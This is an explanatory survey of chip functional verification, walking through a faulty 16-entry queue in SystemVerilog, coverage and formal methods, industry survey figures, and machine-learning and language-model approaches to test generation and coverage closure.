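# Automating chip verification with AI: the state of the field and its open problems

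## What is chip verification, and why does it take so much of the work?

Functional verification is the part of chip development in which engineers check, before manufacture, that a chip's logic does what its specification requires. Designers describe a digital chip in code that resembles a computer program, and software derives the circuit from it. Verification engineers spend months running this code through simulators and mathematical provers to find mistakes. They can fix a mistake found at this stage by editing the code and rerunning the checks. A mistake that survives into finished silicon can require a respin, which is another round of manufacturing to correct the chip, or can reach customers, as the faulty division in Intel's Pentium processor did in the 1990s. The industry estimates that verification takes about half of project time, which is the main reason engineers have tried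 to automate it, first with conventional machine learning and now with language models.

### From specification to tapeout

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route to a chip. Architects write a specification of the chip's functions and interfaces, with targets for performance, power and area. Designers refine this into a plan of internal blocks and then into RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes the chip's logic clock cycle by clock cycle and is usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a gate-level netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Physical design then places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them. After final checks, the company releases the design for manufacture, a step called tapeout, and engineers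 test the first chips in the laboratory.

Each of these steps has some form of verification, and a defect found at any step can send the designers back to an earlier one. Functional verification checks the logic in the RTL and the netlist. Separate tools check whether signals arrive in time and whether the layout obeys the factory's rules. Most functional verification happens on the RTL because it is available early, simulates faster than a netlist and is easy to change.

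After submitting the design of MOSAIX, a detector chip for the ALICE experiment at CERN, its engineers used their records to count errors by stage. According to *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026), 38% were at the RTL level. The rest came from a second version of the RTL with triplicated logic (to protect against radiation), the netlist, and the verification environment itself. The verification team averaged one and a half full-time posts, and seven months passed between the first netlist and submission. It was hard to predict when the work would end because one block had complex, interacting control logic.

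### A queue that loses a word

Consider a queue, the component that holds data words between a part of a chip that produces them and a part that consumes them. This one has 16 entries of 32 bits each and a single clock. In any cycle the producer may request a write (`wr_en`) and the consumer may request a read (`rd_en`), and words leave in the order in which they came. A signal named `wr_ready` tells the producer that the queue accepts its word. Under the specification a full queue still accepts a word if a read in the same cycle frees an entry. The RTL that matters is short:

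```systemverilog
assign full     = (count == 16);
assign wr_ready = !full || rd_en;      // room already, or a read is making room
assign do_read  = rd_en && (count != 0);
assign do_write = wr_en && !full;      // wrong: should be wr_en && wr_ready
```

On each clock cycle, the queue stores the incoming word if `do_write` is high, discards the oldest word if `do_read` is high, and adjusts `count`. Suppose it holds words 1 to 16, and the consumer reads word 1 in the same cycle that the producer offers word 17. `wr_ready` is high, so the producer treats word 17 as delivered. But `do_write` is low because the queue was full at the start of the cycle, so word 17 is never stored. The queue now holds 15 words and word 17 is lost, yet nothing crashes and the remaining words come out in order.

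To find such a fault an engineer first needs stimulus, the sequence of inputs applied to the design under test. A directed test spells out one situation by hand:

```systemverilog
for (int i = 1; i <= 16; i++) write(i);   // fill the queue
write_and_read(17);                       // both requests in one cycle
repeat (16) read();                       // drain it
```

On its own this test detects nothing, since it only makes the fault happen. A checker has to decide whether the outputs are right, and for that it needs an independent source of right answers. Here a plain software list will do:

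```systemverilog
logic [31:0] model[$];                    // the reference model
logic [31:0] expected;

always @(posedge clk) begin
  if (rd_en && model.size() > 0) begin
    expected = model.pop_front();
    if (rd_data !== expected) $error("wrong word");
  end
  if (wr_en && wr_ready) model.push_back(wr_data);
end
```

The list is the reference model, an independent program that computes the expected outputs. It adds each word the design accepts and removes one at each read. During the drain, words 2 to 16 match. On the last read, the model outputs word 17 but the design outputs the stale word 1 still stored at its read position, so the checker reports an error.

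The test would have missed the fault if the engineer had used the design's own `empty` signal in the checker where the code above has `model.size() > 0`. The faulty queue raises `empty` after word 16, so the checker would have skipped the last comparison and the test would have passed. This is a false pass, a verification result that accepts a faulty design, and it would have happened because the checker relied on the logic it was supposed to test.

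The testbench is the program that applies the stimulus, watches the outputs and runs the checkers. A testbench for a queue fits on a page, but one for a processor or a network switch can grow into a large software project. The industry therefore has a standard class library and set of conventions for building reusable testbenches, called the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM). In a UVM testbench, a driver turns an abstract operation such as "write 17" into signal changes, a monitor turns signal changes back into operations, and a scoreboard compares those operations with the reference model. A team that has built these parts for one block can reuse them when the block becomes part of a larger chip.

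### Choosing the tests

Engineers have to choose which inputs to test because there are usually far too many to try them all. A multiplier with two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion pairs a second, a simulator would need some 10²² years to test them. A simple multiplier is in one respect easier to test than the queue, because its output depends only on its present inputs, while the queue's behaviour depends on its history. The queue's bug needs at least 17 cycles after reset to appear, and with 34 input bits in each cycle (32 of data and two requests) there are 2⁵⁷⁸ different input sequences of that length. Most of them differ only in the data and exercise the logic identically, so the difficulty is knowing which differences matter.

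Engineers therefore sample. In constrained-random testing, they write rules that keep the inputs legal, and a generator produces random inputs within those rules, often for millions of cycles. Random inputs reach combinations that nobody thought of, but how many they reach depends heavily on the rules. If read and write requests each arrive with probability one half in every cycle, independently of each other, a calculation of the queue's occupancy shows that the lost-word situation comes up about once in 128 cycles, so a test of a few seconds will meet it many times. If writes instead arrive a quarter of the time and reads three quarters of the time, which might well be realistic for a fast consumer, the queue hardly ever fills and the situation comes up about once in 5 × 10¹⁵ cycles. At a million simulated cycles a second, it would take more than 150 years on average to appear.

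A team can correct for this only if it notices that a situation has not occurred, and coverage measures help it do so. Code coverage is the share of the RTL's lines, branches, signal changes or states that the tests have exercised, and simulators collect it automatically. It is a weak guide here because it can reach 100% without the tests triggering the bug. A test that fills the queue with varied data and then drains it executes every line and takes every branch, but never reads and writes at the same time while the queue is full.

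Functional coverage is the share of engineer-defined situations, called bins, that the tests have reached. For the queue an engineer might define:

```systemverilog
covergroup queue_cg @(posedge clk);
  level: coverpoint count {
    bins none = {0};  bins some = {[1:15]};  bins all = {16};
  }
  wr:   coverpoint wr_en;
  rd:   coverpoint rd_en;
  both: cross level, wr, rd;
endgroup
```

The last line of the group combines three levels of occupancy with the presence or absence of each request, which makes 12 bins. One of them is "full, with a write and a read together". After a night of random tests with the fast consumer, that bin would still be empty, and the engineer would know to change the rules or write a directed test. This works only because somebody thought of combining occupancy with the two requests. A filled bin shows only that a situation occurred, not whether the design handled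 it properly. To measure how well their testbench catches mishandling, engineers plant faults in copies of the design, called mutants, and count how many it detects.

Coverage closure is the iterative work of reaching every remaining coverage target or justifying its omission, and it takes up much of the later part of a project. More computing time does not always help. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) describes an example from a graphics-style processor for general computation. Running the random generator with many different seeds raised coverage only to the limit of what that generator could produce. The remaining gaps required other kinds of stimulus, such as exceptions, privileged operations and bus errors.

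### Assertions and proofs

An assertion is a precise statement of required behaviour over time. One for the queue reads:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  full && wr_en && rd_en |=> full);
```

The symbol `|=>` means that whenever the left side holds, the right side must hold one cycle later. Here, if a full queue removes one word and adds another in the same cycle, it must still be full in the next, except during reset. In the faulty design, `count` drops to 15 and the assertion fails in the next cycle, long before a wrong word reaches the output. Assertions are valuable for debugging because they fail close to the cause of the error.

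A simulator evaluates an assertion only on the inputs that the tests supply. A formal verification tool instead treats the design as a set of logical equations and uses a solver to decide whether any permitted sequence of inputs, starting from reset, can violate the property. For the faulty queue, it would return a 17-cycle counterexample in which 16 writes are followed by a simultaneous write and read, even if nobody had thought of that scenario. Once the designer has corrected the line, the tool can prove the property for sequences of every length. The proof is simple in this case because adding one word to a full queue while removing another leaves 16 words, whatever happened before.

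Larger designs are rarely this easy to prove correct. The queue's 16 entries alone have 2⁵¹² possible contents, but a formal tool can still check this property because it does not depend on them. When a property depends on a lot of stored data or on long histories, the number of states can overwhelm the solver, which Zheng and colleagues name as the main limit on formal methods. Teams therefore choose where to use formal proof. The plan in *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* reserves it for control logic that arbitrates between competing requests, where simulation is weakest and the state space is small enough for a solver to handle.

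A completed proof covers only the properties the engineer wrote down. A queue that kept `count` at 16 but stored zero in place of word 17 would satisfy the assertion above, and catching that bug would take another property that follows a word from input to output. Wrong assumptions can also hide bugs. A formal tool needs a statement of which inputs are legal, and an engineer might assume that the producer never writes to a full queue. The left side of the assertion can then never hold, so the tool reports a successful proof for the faulty design. A proof that succeeds only because the situation the property describes can never occur is called a vacuous proof.

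Sign-off is the formal decision that there is enough evidence to proceed to tapeout. For the logic, that evidence usually consists of coverage results with a reason for each unreached target, a record of proofs and their assumptions, and the history of bugs found and fixed. Zheng and colleagues write that "no single metric can establish verification completeness", so someone has to weigh all of this evidence together. A manufacturable chip also requires more than functional evidence. Engineers must still simulate the gates with realistic delays, check timing across variations in manufacture and temperature, examine signals that cross from one clock to another, verify the circuitry the factory uses to test each chip, and show that the netlist is equivalent to the RTL.

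### How much effort, and with what success

In the 2026 Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study, Siemens reports that verification takes on average 49% of project time for IC/ASIC designs (chips with fixed logic) and 51% for FPGAs (chips whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture). The study is the latest edition of the industry's longest survey on the subject, which has been run by Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, a company that sells chip-design and verification software. A popular figure puts verification at 70% of a project's effort, but Foster (2013) was unwilling to endorse it, writing that the effort would be difficult to quantify even after reviewing the data, though it seemed to be growing.

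Zheng and colleagues, however, cite estimates that verification takes 60 to 70% of development cost and schedule. The numbers may measure different things. Zheng and colleagues also quote the 2024 edition of the survey, in which IC/ASIC teams at their peak averaged more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spent about half of their time on verification. That is the equivalent of about 20 of 26 people working on verification at the peak, even if verification takes only half of the project's time.

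Despite all this effort, chips usually do not work the first time. The survey counts a project as a first-silicon success if the first manufactured version of the chip needs no respin before production. In 2026, only 5% of the 320 participants who worked on IC/ASIC projects reported one, compared with 14.4% in 2024. FPGAs need no respin, so the survey asked the 284 participants who worked on FPGA projects about bugs that reached production, and 98% reported at least one non-trivial bug.

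Earlier editions reported higher rates of first-silicon success, at 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, according to a Siemens executive quoted in Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. More projects are also running late. Siemens reported 66% of IC/ASIC projects behind schedule in *Part 12* of its account of the 2022 edition, and Foster reported 75% for 2024 in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The summary of Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* states that most projects are late.

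| Edition | Source of participants | First-silicon success | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | industry lists | 32% | – |
| 2022 | industry lists | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | sample provider | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | sample provider | 5% | "most" |

The second column affects how the third should be read. From 2007 to 2022, the survey recruited from industry lists, including the members of Siemens' own training site. From 2024, it used a commercial sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. According to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, results from before and after this change are not directly comparable. The fall from 24% to 14% spans the change, so some of it may reflect a different set of respondents.

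The fall from 14.4% to 5% is better evidence because both figures come from the same side of the break, but I have some reservations. Five per cent of 320 people is 16 people. Sampling error alone would not plausibly produce a drop this large, but a change in who answered could, and the 2026 participants came in particularly large numbers from processor, graphics and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Certain questions in the 2024 edition also had a high rate of non-response. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 describes a sample drawn from "multiple acquired industry lists", which is hard to reconcile with the later account of a sample provider. The decline seems credible, but its exact rate is much less so.

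The sponsor, Siemens, also sells verification tools. In the article that reported the "astonishing" fall to 14%, the same executive presented Siemens' new tools with AI agents as a response to it. This does not make the numbers wrong, but the industry has no independent series of comparable length to check them against.

Logic and functional errors, like those in the queue example, remain a major cause of respins. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing among the reported causes, without giving percentages. In Foster's interpretation, chips have become systems of processors and software whose failures arise between the parts. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can still fail after coverage closes and formal properties pass. A flawless queue, for example,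 could overflow in use because the firmware drains it more slowly than anyone had assumed.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the survey cannot test it, and Foster says the study does not establish a cause for the decline. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* noted in 2025 that the decline was especially pronounced among car makers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own, which would suggest inexperience as much as complexity. The figures also cannot show whether AI has helped or harmed, although 82.8% of the participants already use some form of it beyond the pilot stage, according to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*.

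## What could machine learning do for test generation before language models?

When a coverage bin stays empty after a run of random tests, an engineer usually adjusts the random generator's settings and runs it again. Coverage-directed test generation automates that loop. A learning program records which settings each test used and which bins it reached, models the relation between them, and proposes settings for the next batch. In *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, Bennett and Eder (2025) trace this work back to 1997 and ask why so little of it has reached industrial practice, which still relies heavily on random simulation directed by experts.

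An industrial generator can have more than a thousand settings, such as the share of reads among memory commands or the range of addresses. The same settings produce different tests with different random seeds, so a learner can only estimate how much a setting changes the chance of reaching a bin.

### Steering the queue

Take the 16-entry queue from the previous section, with its faulty line corrected, and suppose the generator has two settings: the probability of a write request in each cycle and the probability of a read request. They start at 30% and 60%. Between empty and full, the occupancy rises by one when a write comes without a read, which has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. It falls by one when a read comes without a write, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In the long run the queue steps up from any level as often as it steps back down to it, so each level is 0.12/0.42 = 2/7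 as common as the level below. The step up from empty is different, because a read then has no effect and every write raises the occupancy. One word is therefore 0.3/0.42 = 5/7 as common as none. Adding up all the levels shows that the queue is empty half of the time, and the share of cycles in which it is full is

½ × 5/7 × (2/7)¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about 2.5 in every billion. With the rates reversed, each level is 7/2 times as common as the one below, and the queue is full about 71% of the time. The bin for a simultaneous write and read on a full queue would come up once in 2.3 billion cycles under the original settings and about once in eight under the new ones. Nobody has to write a new test, since only two numbers change.

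A learner still has to find those numbers. If it tries only settings close to the original ones and records only whether the bin was hit, it will almost certainly get only zeros and have no way to tell a better setting from a worse one. Average occupancy is more useful to record because it rises as the settings improve, from 0.7 words at the original settings to 8.1 when both rates are 30% and 15.6 when the rates are reversed.

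Steering fails when no setting affects the target. If the generator's settings controlled only the data in each word, the queue would be full in 2.5 of every billion cycles however the learner chose them. If a full queue mishandled one particular 32-bit word and the generator drew words uniformly at random, each write would have a one in 4.3 billion chance of using that word, even with perfect control of the occupancy. An engineer would have to add a setting for the data, and would probably do so only after suspecting a bug that depended on the data.

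*Optimizing Design Verification using Machine Learning* (Hughes, Srinivasan and colleagues) describes work on a similar problem in a cache controller with four processor ports. Each port has a queue for transactions whose addresses collide with another port's. Random addresses seldom collide, so these queues stay almost empty. The team, mostly from the startup VerifAI, varied the transaction types and address ranges at random and trained a neural network to predict queue occupancy from these settings. They searched for the settings with the highest predicted occupancy, simulated those, and retrained the network on the results. Average occupancy rose over successive rounds, and the queues were full more often than with purely random settings.

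### Working backwards from a bin

Fine and Ziv (2003), in *Coverage Directed Test Generation for Functional Verification using Bayesian Networks*, built a model at IBM that could suggest which generator settings would fill an empty bin. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which ones directly influence others. In their networks, some nodes stood for generator settings and others for the attributes that define a bin, with intermediate nodes where an expert suspected a hidden cause. They estimated the probabilities from simulations with known settings and coverage. The network could then run in reverse, computing the settings most likely to fill a given bin.

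They first tried this on a simplified model of a PowerPC processor's pipeline, with 54 legal bins. A training set of 1,000 random instruction sequences had reached 49 of them. The network's sequences reached those 49 and three of the remaining five. They were also shorter, averaging 2.9 cycles, while the random ones ran for 10.

The harder trial was the storage controller of an IBM mainframe, which handles commands from eight processors. Its coverage model had 1,968 legal bins, each a combination of processor, core, command, response and internal pipeline. After 160 training tests of more than half an hour each, 223 bins were still empty. Settings from the network filled all of them within 250 further tests, while the best settings file written by an expert filled about two thirds of them in more than 400 tests. The expert's file is a stronger baseline than random testing, but it stayed the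 same throughout, whereas the network produced a new file for each group of targets.

The network succeeded on bins that no test in its training data had filled, probably because each was a new combination of familiar values. If a bin required a certain command from one processor and a certain response from another, the network could learn something about that pairing from tests that had produced the command or the response separately. It could not learn this way about an event that shares no attributes with others.

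Building the network also took specialist work. For the mainframe, Fine and Ziv connected every setting to every attribute, trained the network, studied which connections were strong, and then split the network in two. Baras, Fine and colleagues (2011) built such networks automatically so that users would not need to know the design. Bennett and Eder found no work that continued this research.

Evolutionary search works without a model of this kind. The program keeps a population of tests or settings, simulates them, scores each by the coverage it achieves, and recombines and alters the best to make the next generation. Bennett and Eder begin their history with 1997 work that evolved assembly programs to test how a processor arbitrates access to its cache. A 2001 project tuned a random instruction generator to fill the buffers of a PowerPC design. It weighted two targets 80 to 20 until it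 met the first, then weighted them equally. Hardware fuzzing, a closely related method, mutates inputs and keeps those that reach something new.

It is hard to say in general how much evolutionary search improved on random testing, because the studies used different designs and coverage measures. Bennett and Eder also found no analysis of how the encoding of tests or the scoring rule affected the results, though both matter. An encoding that suits one generator may not suit another, and a team would apparently have to repeat the search for each new coverage model or design change.

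### Choosing tests before simulating them

Generating a test often takes far less time than simulating it. For the radar signal processor in Infineon's automotive chips, generating a test takes seconds and simulating it takes about two hours. *Novelty-Driven Verification* (Blackmore, Hodson and Schaal, 2021) reports that reaching full functional coverage took around two million tests and six months on about 1,000 machines. About 3,000 of those tests would have been enough to reach the same coverage, but no one knew in advance which ones.

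The team therefore looked for a way to pick tests from a large generated pool. They chose an autoencoder over supervised learning, because supervised learning needs labelled examples and a bin that no test has reached has none. An autoencoder is a neural network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on the configurations of tests already simulated, it reconstructs familiar configurations well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error measures novelty. The program simulates the most novel tests first and retrains the network after each batch. The method needs no coverage data, but it relies on the assumption that unusual configurations tend to cause unusual behaviour.

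On a stored pool of about 85,500 tests and a subset of the coverage model, this ordering closed or nearly closed coverage with 60% fewer tests than random selection. The team estimated that a live project might save more than a million simulations and three months. But the researchers had put the 3,000 useful tests into the pool, so these made up 3.5% of it, compared with 0.15% of the original two million tests. The saving could be quite different when useful tests are that rare.

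*Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (Zheng, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) tested three network configurations on a commercial signal processing unit. All three beat random selection, and the best reached 99.5% coverage with 49% less simulation.

The benefit can vary widely within one design. In a talk at Infineon, Blackmore (2022) discussed another neural test selector that reached one group of coverage targets with 137 tests, 77% fewer than the 587 that random selection needed. For a second group, it needed about 680 tests instead of about 750. A project that must close both groups has to keep running tests after the easier one is complete.

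### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning suits problems where a program must take many steps to reach a goal, such as making at least 16 writes to fill a queue. The program chooses an input, observes how the design's state changes, and receives a reward, usually for new coverage. Over many attempts, it learns which input to choose in each state.

Bennett and Eder judge reinforcement learning the least proven of the techniques they surveyed for coverage closure. Most demonstrations used small designs. One was a compression encoder on which random testing had reached only 28 of 136 coverage bins, and the researchers cut its inputs to four bits to limit the learner to 16 actions. On a traffic-light controller, reinforcement learning helped only in complex signalling scenarios where constrained-random testing struggled. Bennett and Eder found no example of it generating inputs for the functional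 verification of anything as complex as a microprocessor.

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to test generation because most tests add no coverage, so the learner rarely receives any feedback. Early in training, it also explores more or less at random. Results may be better when it chooses generator settings instead of individual inputs. In one study of shared-memory verification, reinforcement learning reached slightly higher coverage than a genetic algorithm and took less time. Bennett and Eder found no other direct comparison between different families of learning.

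### Learning from the RTL

All of these methods treat the design largely as a black box. *Learning Semantic Representations to Verify Hardware Designs* (Vasudevan, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents Design2Vec, a system developed at Google that also takes the RTL as input. It converts the code into a graph whose nodes are statements and whose edges show where control and data can flow. A neural network represents each node as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring nodes, so that it comes to reflect the surrounding logic. Given a branch in the code and the settings of a test, the network outputs the probability that the test will execute that branch. To train the network, the team ran about 1,700 to 2,000 random tests on each design and recorded which branches each test executed.

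A learner that knows branches only by number can infer nothing about one that no test has executed. Design2Vec can draw on what it learned about nearby branches. To check this, the team evaluated it on combinations in which both the test and the branch were absent from the training data. With 90% of the branches used for training, the accuracies were:

| Method | Ibex, first version | Ibex, second version | TPU |
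|---|---|---|---|
| Design2Vec | 77.8% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Simpler encoding of code paths | 63.2% | 59.0% | 88.6% |
| Neural network without the RTL | 56.8% | 58.2% | 34.7% |
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 50.8% | 54.7% | 68.6% |

Ibex is a small open-source processor, and the TPU is the AI accelerator in Google's data centres. On the TPU, the simpler encoding did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from having any information about the code's structure. The team kept only branches that between 10% and 90% of random tests had executed, so the figures leave out the rarest branches.

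The team used the network to generate tests for rare branches. A program starts from random settings, repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the predicted probability of reaching the target, and then simulates the most promising candidates. The team compared this method with Vizier, Google's general-purpose optimiser, which does not see the RTL. After 200 Vizier trials on Ibex, 22 branches remained unexecuted. Both tools later reached three of these, Design2Vec in 3 to 25 simulations and Vizier in 24 to 93. Each tool also reached a few that the other missed. At least 14 were reached by neither tool (the paper's text gives 16 and its table 14). For three hard branches of the TPU, Design2Vec needed 2, 17 and 17 simulations, while Vizier needed 90, 22 and 78.

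These counts are small, and Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because Vizier was used to raise total coverage while Design2Vec targeted one branch at a time. The results still show that a design's structure can help a learner reach behaviour for which it has no positive examples.

### Shortening repeated runs

After each change to the design, engineers repeat much of their simulation to check that the change hasn't broken anything. This repeated run is called a regression. Infineon's 3,000 useful radar tests formed one, and a standard ranking algorithm had selected them without machine learning. A learning algorithm can also use the project's history. Some methods that Bennett and Eder review group similar tests so that a few can stand for many, and one uses the edits to the RTL to predict which existing tests are likely to fail.

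A commercial simulator can log the random choices and coverage of every run, and a learner can use that record to favour choices that added coverage and drop those that only repeated it. Synopsys, which sells simulators, promotes machine learning in *Functional Chip Design Verification* as a way to find bugs earlier, close coverage faster and shorten turnaround. According to a column on the trade site SemiWiki, commercial tools are beginning to deploy AI-driven random simulation at scale. Google's *Adaptive Test Generation for Fast Functional Coverage Closure* (Nazi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that automatically extracts the dependencies between coverage points from the design, and the accompanying presentation reports a speedup of up to 21.7 times. Such figures come from the companies that built the tools, and "up to" gives the best case, not the typical one.

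A shorter regression may also miss bugs. Two tests that fill the same bins can exercise different data or timing, and only one may expose a fault. If a learner drops that test as redundant, coverage stays the same but the fault becomes harder to find.

### Bins that no test has reached

Learning works best on bins that tests reach occasionally, but late in a project the remaining bins are often ones that no test has reached. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking near misses. If a bin requires several conditions in the same cycle, the learner first makes each condition more common, which raises the chance that they will coincide. This is like tracking the queue's occupancy before it has ever been full. The method fails if the conditions cannot occur together.

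A bin may also be impossible to fill, and coverage data alone cannot distinguish this from bad luck. Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, combined learning with formal proof to deal with both problems. They used two blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip: an encryption engine (AES) and a source of random numbers. Ordinary regressions of 3,000 and 10,000 runs had left 44 and 202 bins empty. The team traced each empty bin back through the RTL and the testbench to the settings that could affect it, and then gave three methods 20 further simulations each:

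| Method | New bins, AES | New bins, random-number source |
|---|---|---|
| Continued constrained-random testing | 1 | 13 |
| Random choice among the relevant settings | 3 | 21 |
| Bayesian optimisation of those settings | 14 | 42 |

Bayesian optimisation fits a model that predicts the result of an untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction, then uses both to choose what to simulate next. In one experiment, a formal tool examined the 190 coverage bins that Bayesian optimisation had left empty. It proved that 12 were unreachable, found ways to reach 116, and could not decide the other 62. Another 20 simulations per block, guided by these findings, filled 20 more bins in one block and 93 in the other. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment does not show how much of the later gain came from the formal analysis and how much from the additional simulations.

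### What engineers still have to supply

What a model has learned can go out of date when the design changes. On the first version of Infineon's radar processor, engineers kept adding rules to exclude unsupported configurations. The generator then produced different tests from the same starting points, and tests that had once added coverage no longer did. Blackmore and colleagues solved this by storing the generated tests as files, most of which remained usable. A model that links settings to coverage would still need retraining. Bennett and Eder criticise much of the research for treating verification as a problem to solve once, although in industry it continues throughout development. Training can also take much longer than the time it saves, as it did for an earlier neural method cited by Gogri, Hu and colleagues (2020) in *Machine Learning Guided Stimulus Generation for Functional Verification*.

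Most of these learners also relied on generators that engineers had built to produce only legal inputs. Learners that produced inputs directly either worked only on designs that accept any input or needed hand-written rules to keep the inputs legal. The learners did not check whether the design's outputs were correct. If the queue's checker relied on the faulty `empty` signal, a learner could fill the critical bin millions of times and every test would still pass.

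Most results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still compare new methods with random testing. Bennett and Eder found it to be the most common baseline, and Liu and colleagues used it in October 2026, alongside random search over a reduced set of settings. Their own method uses Bayesian optimisation, which remains in active research use in a field that now also uses language models in the coverage loop. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described simulation with directed or constrained-random stimulus as the dominant approach in industry.

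## Can language models reach the behaviour that tests have missed?

When random tests leave part of a design untouched, an engineer can read the code and work out which inputs would reach it. The learning methods of the previous section mostly adjust the generator's settings by trial and error, without analysing the code. A language model can attempt this analysis because the specification, the RTL, the coverage report and the test it has to write are all text. Since 2023, researchers have built loops in which a model proposes stimulus, a simulator runs it, and the new coverage report goes back to the model. With recent models, these loops cover nearly all of the code in blocks of several thousand lines, although researchers have seldom compared them with the best older methods.

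### From an empty bin to a test

Suppose random tests of the 16-entry queue have left the bin for a simultaneous write and read on a full queue empty. A control program builds a prompt from the specification, the RTL and the coverage report, and the model has to work out how to reach that bin. Reset sets `count` to zero, each write without a read raises it by one, and the queue is full when it equals 16. After reset, the test therefore needs 16 writes without a read, followed by one cycle with both requests. The model writes this test as code, which the control program compiles and runs in the simulator. The next prompt includes the error message if the code did not compile, or the new coverage report if it did. The loop continues until no target bins remain empty or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

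A language model that reads the condition doesn't need near misses to guide it, unlike a learner that adjusts settings. This advantage is even larger when the condition depends on a specific data value. If the RTL had a branch for one 32-bit word, random writes would almost never trigger it, but the model could copy the word from the code into the test.

Formal tools can also work out what a condition requires, and their answer is certain if they finish. A language model's answer is a guess, but a single simulation run shows whether the test reached its target.

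The simulator may not detect when a test reaches its target by improper means. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (Mohan, 2026) uses the term "dirty coverage" for coverage that a test gains by breaking the rules of the design's interface. Such a test exercises the code under conditions that the finished chip should never encounter. A test can also use simulator commands to force an internal signal to a value, which covers the code behind it without showing that any real input could reach that code. Some loops forbid those commands.

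### The first loops

In *LLM4DV*, Zhang, Szekely and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of functional coverage bins and asked for input values that would fill them. They later extended the work to six models and eight designs with 3,883 bins in all. Each prompt after the first listed a sample of the bins still empty. The models tended to repeat earlier mistakes, so the program cleared the conversation and started again whenever recent answers had filled fewer than three new bins. A trial could use up to 700 messages.

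The team compared the models with 100,000 random inputs and with a formal tool that had 48 hours for each run. These are the results for the five larger designs, with the strongest model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Design | Bins | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random inputs | Formal tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex processor | 196 | 100% | 15.3% | 100% |
| MIPS processor | 195 | 89.7% | 14.4% | 100% |
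| Ibex instruction decoder | 2,107 | 95.2% | 54.8% | 99.95% |
| Stride detector | 1,034 | 98.8% | 0% | 99.6% |
| Weight memory of an AI accelerator | 324 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |

The stride detector looks for series of numbers that rise or fall by a constant step. Random numbers almost never form such a series, but a model that has read the description can write one. However, the random baseline was weak because it drew from the legal range of inputs with no further constraints. An engineer would have added rules to make interesting cases more common. The formal tool equalled or beat the model on four of the five designs and failed almost completely on the fifth, so a team that already had such a tool would have gained little from the model on those four.

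*VerilogReader* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) aimed at code coverage instead. The program marks every unexecuted line of the RTL "TO BE COVERED", because GPT-4 reached full coverage with shorter inputs when given this format than when given the simulator's own reports. In one example, a circuit outputs `a` when `sel` is high and `b` otherwise, and the second case is marked. GPT-4 replied that `sel` must be zero and that the values of `a` and `b` do not matter. A second prompt turned this reasoning into input values the program could use.

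On 18 designs of up to about 100 lines, the loop reached full line coverage with far fewer inputs than random testing. For designs with memory, random testing often failed to finish within its one-minute limit. In larger state machines, the model has to find a path through many states, and each step depends on the one before. GPT-4 Turbo covered nearly every line after 20 calls when there were 16 states, but never covered more than half when there were more than 64. Hand-written advice on how to test a design did not always help. On two designs, it made the model's inputs less varied and slowed the search.

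### Larger designs and newer models

Lowe, Hilaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Cov*, start from the specification and at first show the model only the design's input and output ports. They argue that a model that sees the RTL too early may write tests that share the design's mistakes. The model writes a constrained-random test, and the program runs it with 20 random seeds before revealing the RTL. For up to 20 rounds, the program then picks a module with unexecuted lines, marks those lines and asks the model for a new or revised test.

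The team used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 26 designs of 14 to about 4,500 lines. It reached 100% line coverage on 16 of them, the largest of which had 630 lines. Beyond that size, coverage fell steadily, from 96.5% at 778 lines to 76.8% at 2,004 and 49.3% at 4,492. These figures merge the tests from several independent runs, so a single run would typically do worse. Short designs can also be hard to cover. The loop was still at 80% after 20 rounds on a 21-line cipher. The team also had the model list a design's features and write a separate test for each one before entering the loop. This raised coverage of a random-number generator of about 4,100 lines from 55.6% to 70.9% but made no difference to the cipher.

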